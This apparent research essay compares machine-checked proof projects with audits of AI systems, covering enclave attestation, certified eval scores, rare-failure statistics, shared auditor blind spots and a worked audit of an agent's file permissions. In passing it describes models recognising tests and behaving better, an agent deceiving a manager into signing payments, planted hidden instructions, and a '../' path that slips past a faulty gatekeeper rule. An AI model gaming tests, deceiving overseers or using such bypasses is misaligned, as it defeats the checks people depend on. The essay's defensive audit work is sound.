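The signature can be trusted only if the chip is secure, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on such hardware. They suggest running the audit on chips from different makers, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. But the company must then entrust its weights to every chip, and one broken chip can leak them. Lean's users face no such trade-off when they add a second checker, because a proof contains no secrets.

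In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described GPU enclaves as limited to a single GPU, which is far too little for the largest models. By November, *Double Blind Evals* (2026) had reported the first test of a proprietary, near-frontier model inside GPU enclaves. Its developers name large clusters of machines as the next step.

Customers mostly can't yet check which model is answering them. Microsoft Azure offers a service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Anthropic has published a technical design for something similar. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented such a service for customers, and that Google's Gemini service didn't offer one.

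### What a certified score leaves open

Suppose a certificate shows that a model refused 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests. The company may still have trained the model on those requests, or run twenty tests and certified only the three best results. The model may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual. The requests may also be a poor sample of what criminals ask. South and colleagues concede that a certificate "is only as useful as the evaluation itself".

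To stop the company from choosing favourable tests, an outside party could fix the list in advance, much as a trusted person writes the statement for Lean's comparator. Keeping the questions secret would stop the company from training on them, and enclaves make this possible. But then the public can't judge whether the questions are any good, and has to trust whoever approved them.

A model's weights are only part of a product. A fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover the filters, instructions and tools that a company adds later, unless the certificate includes them. Tests of AI agents, which may run other programs for hours, also need evidence about those programs.

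### Proofs about the software around a model

The third kind of claim doesn't require anyone to understand the model. For example, an AI agent might request payments through a small program that is meant to release each one only if it carries a manager's valid digital signature for that amount and recipient. The theorem to prove is that the program follows this rule whatever text the agent produces.

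The proof doesn't rely on the agent, just as Lean's kernel doesn't rely on tactics. But the theorem doesn't cover every way the system could fail. The agent might find another route to the bank or deceive the manager into signing. Somebody might steal the signing key, or the cryptography might fail.

People have proved claims like this about ordinary software for years, as the engineers and players of the verification games did for command injection in Hadoop. AI is now making the work easier. In *ConVer* (2026), language models write a contract for each part of a program, stating what that part requires and what it guarantees, and a conventional verifier checks the contracts. On 24 difficult programs, this raised the share verified from 42% to 62%. The models were much weaker than the strongest available in 2026, so a higher share is probably possible.

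Brundage and colleagues want to use such methods on the auditors' own tools, including software that analyses confidential documents. The programs that produce zero-knowledge proofs and run enclaves are obvious candidates, since a bug in either could let a false score be certified.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts: a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. It argues that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that a system is safe, because society already demands high standards of critical infrastructure and AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous when they fail. It also argues that testing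 alone can't give enough confidence.

Critics mainly doubt that anyone can write the specification. A rule such as "Don't help anyone make a dangerous pathogen" needs exact definitions of "help" and "dangerous". If the definitions are too narrow, a correct proof may still permit a disaster, just as a correct proof of the Erdős–Straus conjecture without the word "positive" would miss the intended problem. There are also no familiar theorems about harm to test the definitions against.

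Modelling the world is just as difficult, as the verification competition shows. One of its problems concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The verifier can't analyse a real runway, so a second neural network generates the camera's pictures from four numbers. The proof covers only pictures that the second network can generate, so it doesn't apply to fog if that network can't produce it. Another problem tests whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves, in some cases by only a hundredth of a millimetre.

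Supporters can reply that the model of the world can be inaccurate as long as it is cautious, meaning that it includes everything that could happen. The Busy Beaver deciders used sets that included many configurations the machine never reaches, and the proofs were still valid. A model of a road could likewise allow pedestrians to run faster than any human can. This is a good reply when the physics is simple. But the volunteers could prove that their sets included every configuration the machine can reach, because a Turing machine's table defines exactly what it can do. No such table exists for a city full of people, so somebody has to judge whether the model is cautious enough.

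Another argument for proofs is that they list their assumptions, even the doubtful ones. Engineers can then install sensors to monitor whether the assumptions hold, and have a simpler system take over when they fail. Ordinary safety tests also rest on assumptions, but often nobody has written them down.

So far the approach has come closest to working for small controllers. The 2026 competition included control tasks in which two to six numbers fully describe the state and the networks have up to 4,000 parameters. For these tasks, the verifiers had to cover every state within fixed limits. For a general-purpose assistant, nobody has a usable specification of harm or a model of the people it talks to. Developers can avoid both problems by specifying what the agent is permitted to do instead of defining harm, as in the payment example. But a proof about permissions doesn't protect against an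 agent that does harm through conversation alone.

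## Which practices carry over from proofs to AI audits

Auditors can treat a program that releases payments only with a manager's signature almost like a theorem, but they can't treat an assistant's conversations that way. Most AI products have parts of both kinds, so which practices auditors can borrow from proof projects depends on the claim they are checking.

Nobody seems to have published a side-by-side comparison of proof projects and AI audits. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) come closest in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. They argue that free proof checking leaves people with the harder job of deciding what a checked statement means. They apply this argument to software, cryptography and regulated decision systems, but not to tests of AI models or to crowds of auditors. Nobody has tested the conclusions of the comparison below.

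| Case | How people split the work | What certified a piece | What people still judged | How anyone knew it was complete | How errors came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Busy Beaver value | Volunteers wrote deciders for machines that interested them | Matching results from two programs, later Coq | 121 lines of definitions and theorem | Coq generated every machine itself | Disagreement between programs, later rejection by Coq |
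| Kepler conjecture | Lemmas from a shared book, plus large calculations | HOL Light and Isabelle | The final statement and some definitions copied by hand | A theorem that the parts suffice | Writing the argument out in detail, then formalising it |
| Equational Theories Project | One claimant per task, any method | Lean | Definitions and unverified scripts | A fixed list of 22,028,942 questions | Rejection by Lean, user reports about scripts |
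| mathlib | Anyone proposes a change | Lean | Definitions, design and relevance | The library has no end | Linters, reviewers and later users |
| AI-written proof libraries | People set goals, agents prove statements | Lean, sometimes with comparator | Whether a statement means what it should | No gaps left in the stated theorem | Attempts to disprove or use a statement |
| Flow Jam and Paradox | Puzzle levels made from one program | A type-checker | Which functions need trusted input | Every variable had a label | Conflicts that players couldn't remove |
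| DEF CON 2024 | Participants picked their own targets | Nothing, though a log recorded every prompt | Whether a flaw mattered and contradicted the model card | Nobody knew | Participants' reports |
| Outside audits of AI companies | Company and auditor agree on the scope | Usually nothing, sometimes a rerun test | Almost everything | Nobody knows | Attacks, documents and interviews |

The biggest difference between proof projects and AI audits is in knowing when the work is complete. The proof library mathlib can stay unfinished, because each theorem is useful whether or not another is added. But a single missed flaw can overturn an audit's verdict that a model is safe.

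A certificate also provides no assurance until somebody checks it. *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit* (2026) describes an independent audit of a published certificate for a theorem in analysis. The audit found several defects that affected the proof.

### Four conditions that AI audits only partly meet

In the successful proof projects, the object under study did not change, people could agree on what to prove, a machine could check each piece with little computation, and the pieces provably covered the whole problem.

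An AI system may change in the middle of an audit, whereas a Turing machine's table never does. Fingerprints can record which version the auditors examined, and mathlib's practices are a model for keeping results current. According to Baanen and colleagues, its maintainers recheck the library after every change and keep a renamed theorem's old name working for several months, with a warning. An auditor could note which components each finding depends on and repeat the related tests after an update. This saves less work for a model than for a library. Lean can trace which proofs use a changed definition, but retraining may alter any of a model's answers, so the auditor has to repeat every test of its behaviour.

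Even in mathematics, people can fail to agree on the statement being proved. OpenAI's ten results from August came with 20.6 megabytes of Lean proofs and only 55.6 kilobytes of statements for people to read, by Kallel and El Louadi's count. But those statements used 218 custom definitions instead of mathlib's, and the only review recorded in the release was by AI agents. Four weeks later, people were still arguing about one of the results, a counterexample to a conjecture about when an algebra built from a group determines that group. Its statement is only 223 lines long, but few people both know the field well and read Lean fluently.

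Kallel and El Louadi also mention that in Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, the constant c in the density bound may differ from one packing to another, as Scharf noticed in 2017. They think the intended statement needs a single constant for all packings. A kernel can't detect such a difference. It does little harm here because c/r still shrinks to zero for any one packing as r grows.

AI tests can have wrong answers in their answer keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 had incorrect or unphysical reference answers. Physicists can settle such questions by argument, but people who disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss drug doses may never agree on a right answer.

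According to Kallel and El Louadi, no machine can certify that a formal statement matches an informal question. To compare the two, the machine would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to judge whether that version was right. This argument shows that the judgement can't be a proof, but not that only people can make it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) suggests testing whether people or AI agents judge better by rechecking a random sample of each group's comparisons and counting how often each group was wrong.

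Auditors can reduce disagreement by settling the wording of each claim before they start. On the platform that Claude used for Fermat's Last Theorem, people review a project's goal, definitions and main milestones, while agents add the other theorems freely (*Prove2Me*, 2026). Auditors could settle their claims, definitions of failure and main tests in the same way, and let testers use any method.

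Some audit findings are easy to check, such as a prompt that makes a model reveal a password, but a lawyer has to judge a report of bad legal advice. If AI agents write 1,000 such reports a week and five lawyers can each judge 20, 900 reports go unreviewed every week. Doubling the number of agents would raise that to 1,900.

In proof projects, people read only the final statement and its definitions and leave the rest to checkers. *ProofVMM* (2026) calls this division of labor essential for proofs as long as the 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But an audit report rarely has a short statement from which everything else follows mechanically.

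The bbchallenge volunteers could prove that their tree contained every five-state machine, but auditors have no complete list of the ways a model can fail. Auditors can check every possibility only when the possibilities are few and exactly defined, as with the settings that control which files a program may open.

### How much a clean test is worth

If the volunteers had used a method that gives one wrong verdict in a million, they could expect about 181 wrong verdicts over 181,385,789 machines. Most might be harmless, but a single machine that halts after step 47,176,870 would make the theorem false, and nobody would know which verdicts to recheck. For a 95% chance of no errors, the method could be wrong only about once in 3.5 billion verdicts.

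AI auditors can't get close to the assurance of a machine-checked proof by testing. If a million independent tests produce no failures, the 3/n rule still gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 3,000 failures per billion uses. Such tests put no limit on what an attacker who chooses the inputs can achieve.

A clean test is worth more when the fault is common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two possible failure rates, one twice the other, and calculates how strongly a clean result favours the lower one. With 520 prompts, the size of a public test called AdvBench:

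- If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate.
- If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely.

If an auditor can run at most 100,000 prompts and the higher rate is below about 14 in a million, a clean result favours the lower rate by less than two to one. Kaur concludes that today's public tests are adequate for common kinds of harm but orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

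Improving an attack can help auditors more than adding prompts. Suppose a team of attackers can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. Its failure against a new model is then nine times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the team could also break 85% of safe models, failure would be only 1.5 times as likely. The published success rate could be 90% in both cases, so auditors also need to try their attacks on models they have good reason to believe are safe. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines the related problem of when such success rates can be compared between systems.

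Some of the information that a pass-or-fail test throws away can be recovered. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to predict failures that a small test is too small to contain:

1. For each test question, estimate the probability of a harmful answer. This may be one in a thousand even if the first answer looks fine.
2. Take the ten questions with the highest scores on a scale based on these probabilities.
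3. Fit a line showing how the highest scores grow with the number of questions.
4. Extend the line to the number of questions that users will ask.

In one test that used 900 questions to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for early warning but too rough for a guarantee. The method also assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from their failures.

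Average accuracy can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test released in November, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, these five succeeded on an average of only 85.8% of families, failing at least once in about one family in seven. All five scored 100% when one success per family was enough, so a test that allows retries would have missed these failures.

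These figures aren't failure rates for ordinary use, because each family began with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. But they are a good reason for auditors to repeat their tests. Unlike a Lean user who checks a proof twice with the same software, a person who asks a model the same question twice can't expect the same answer.

### Flaws that every auditor misses

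If two auditors each miss 10% of flaws, and they miss them independently, together they miss 1%. Now suppose that each still misses 10%, but 5% of flaws are of a kind that nobody notices. Each auditor then misses 5/95 of the remaining flaws. If those misses are independent, both auditors miss (5/95)², or about 0.28%, of the remaining flaws. Together they miss 5% + 0.95 × 0.28%, or about 5.3%, of all flaws. A third auditor lowers this only to about 5.01%, and adding more can't lower it below 5%.

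AI auditors seem to share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Models agreed more often if they came from the same developer or were individually more accurate. Better models may therefore add less as second opinions than their scores suggest. Using another kind of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two systems built specifically to make such decisions. Both kinds made errors in many of the same places, so combining them brought only small gains.

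Adding people should help, since they have different experience and can notice harms in the real world. But *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in a simple question about cause and effect often trips up people and language models in similar ways. The study was about everyday reasoning, so it is only weak evidence about auditing, but it is still a reason to measure whether the people and models on a team have independent blind spots instead of assuming they do.

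Comparing auditors' answers can't reveal what they all miss. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that contradictions expose errors even when no one knows the right answer, since two contradictory claims can't both be true. But if every model makes the same error consistently, there is no contradiction to find.

The best remedy is probably to add a different kind of evidence. Testers who send prompts could work alongside people who read the source code, examine the model's internals or collect customer complaints. Members of the public can also help, as with the DEF CON report on legal advice.

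### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two teams can estimate how many flaws remain from how many of the same flaws they both found. Biologists count fish the same way, by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose team A finds 40 flaws, team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Team B found 20 of A's 40, so it seems to find about half of all flaws. If its 30 flaws are half of them, there are about 60 in total. The teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different flaws, so about ten remain unfound.

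This estimate is too low if some flaws are easy for both teams to find and others are hard for both. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, of which 40 are easy to find and 60 are hard. Each team independently finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each team finds 42 flaws, and 33 are on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 42 × 42 ÷ 33, or about 53. The teams would have found 51 flaws between them and might conclude that they were nearly finished, even though 49 remained.

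Shared blind spots are the extreme case, because flaws that neither team can find don't affect the calculation at all. Two teams that use the same AI model, or exchange tips during the audit, will also find too many of the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate can be too high if the teams divide the system between them, since they will then have few flaws in common however thorough they are. Somebody also has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. If the judges fail to match five of the 20 shared flaws, the estimate rises from 60 to 80.

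For most audits, the estimated total number of flaws is better read as a rough lower limit. Auditors can still use it to decide that they should continue. If two independent teams find 40 and 30 flaws with only two in common, the estimate is 600, far more than the 68 they have found between them.

### An audit of an agent's file permissions

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that helps with a firm's accounts. The agent may read a project folder but may change files only in its "drafts" subfolder. Every request it makes to open, change or delete a file is supposed to go through a small program, the gatekeeper, which allows or refuses it. An outside team wants to audit this arrangement with help from volunteers.

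The team begins by sorting the company's claims by the best evidence available for each.

| Claim | Treatment | Evidence | What people must still decide or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gatekeeper refuses every change outside "drafts" | Certified | A machine-checked proof about its code | Whether the proof defines "outside" correctly |
| Customers run the gatekeeper that the team examined | Certified | A signed fingerprint from the customer's computer | The chip that signs it |
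| The agent can't reach files by another route | Replicated | Two groups separately try every listed combination | Whether the list leaves out a route |
| The agent asks for forbidden access in under 1% of ordinary tasks | Replicated | A second group repeats the tests | Whether the tasks resemble customers' work |
| The agent needs all the access it has | Judged | Written reasons from two reviewers | How much risk the convenience justifies |
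| Permitted changes won't seriously mislead the firm | Judged | Examples reviewed by accountants | What counts as serious |

The first claim shows why people must read the formal statement. Suppose the statement counts a file as inside "drafts" if its address begins with /work/drafts. The address /work/drafts/../payroll meets that test, but it leads to the payroll file because the two dots mean "go up one folder". A kernel would accept a proof that the gatekeeper follows this faulty rule. Volunteers could find such mistakes by submitting addresses that the rule should reject, much as contributors to proof libraries test definitions.

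A proof also needs a list of everything it relies on. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which describes AI agents that write proofs about the timing of computer systems, gives a model. Its list includes the Rocq kernel and compiler, the permitted tactics, the trusted libraries, a plug-in and the auditing script. It warns that a bug in any of them might let an invalid proof through, even if the kernel is sound. The gatekeeper's list would also include the operating system, which has to send every request through the gatekeeper.

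For the third claim, the groups can test every combination. Five operations (read, change, rename, delete and link), four places and three kinds of user give 60 combinations. Each group sets up the agent from the company's public instructions, tries all 60 and publishes its results, and someone investigates every disagreement. The fourth claim concerns the model's behaviour, so the team has to test it by sampling. If the agent makes no forbidden request in 299 randomly chosen tasks, the team can say with 95% confidence that it makes such requests in fewer than 1% of tasks. The team has to repeat this test whenever the company changes the model, but the proof about the gatekeeper remains valid.

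The judged claims need reviewers who don't know what answer the company expects. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a test in which AI models repair software and prove their repairs correct, handles this by giving reviewers separate roles and limiting what each one sees. These reviewers rejected a third to a half of the model-written specifications in one version of the test and nearly two thirds in another. In the file audit, one reviewer could work from the formal rule alone and describe in plain words what it permits. A second could then compare this description with the company's promise to customers.

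The team keeps a public list of open questions. An entry might read, "Nobody has tested shared network drives. Open since 3 March. Unclaimed." Volunteers can claim an item, as they did in the Equational Theories Project, but items that need replication should require a second volunteer from a different group. An item closes only when somebody attaches the evidence, and it reopens if a component it depends on changes. Even an empty list could leave out questions that nobody has raised, so the company and the auditors should also agree in advance on when to stop looking for new ones.

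Someone outside both the company and the audit team plants 20 faults in test copies. One might be a link in "drafts" that leads to the payroll file, another a user with too many rights, and a third a document with hidden instructions to copy salaries into a draft. The outsider leaves some copies unaltered to count false alarms. If the team finds 16 of the 20 faults, its true success rate on faults like these could be from about 56% to 94%. The outsider reports the result for each kind of fault, since a team might find every bad permission and miss every hidden instruction. The test copies never go to customers, and the fingerprints of the released version confirm this.

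### Objections

Customers who see "formally verified" on such an audit may assume that the whole agent is safe, although the proof covers only where the agent can change files. Kallel and El Louadi warn against ever reporting a mechanical pass as though it settled a question of meaning. Several favourable reports can also create "a misleading impression of closure", according to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026). The paper recommends telling readers what reviewers reconstructed, what they took from earlier work and what remains open.

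A summary that lists the certified, replicated and judged claims separately, and gives the number of open items, would answer much of this objection. It won't help customers who see only a badge on a website, so the auditors' contract should forbid the company from using the word "verified" without naming the claim.

Companies also have reason to hide bad results. Suppose an agent has a serious fault, and each audit independently has a 20% chance of missing it. A company that pays for five audits has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean report, which it can publish while withholding the others. A valid mathematical proof remains valid however many attempts failed before it, but those failures matter when judging the system that produced it. Kallel and El Louadi complain that OpenAI gave the cost per problem for its August results but not the number of problems it had attempted.

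The usual remedy for unreported results in medicine is to register a study before it starts. An AI audit could likewise go on a public register with its scope, its auditors and the date its report is due, so that a missing report would be obvious. A company can refuse to register its audits, so the register will work best where a law or a large customer requires it, and where the company can't remove an auditor for finding a problem.

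A public list of open items might also help attackers, who could learn where to look from an entry about untested network drives. For a dangerous flaw, the team can publish only that the item exists and withhold the details until the company has had a fixed time to repair it. Volunteers can't work on the flaw while its details are withheld, but withholding them is probably still justified when the flaw is severe.

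Critics of AI auditing may doubt that these practices would change how companies behave. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports concerns that red teaming can be more performance than risk reduction, partly because the field has no agreed scope or criteria. Certificates could make this worse if auditors spent their time on claims that are easy to prove and neglected harms that are hard to define. Before anyone knows which proofs will succeed, auditors could set aside part of the budget for claims that must be judged rather than proved. They could also name the decision that depends on each claim. Even careful testing for hidden instructions is a performance if the company would release the agent whatever the auditors found.
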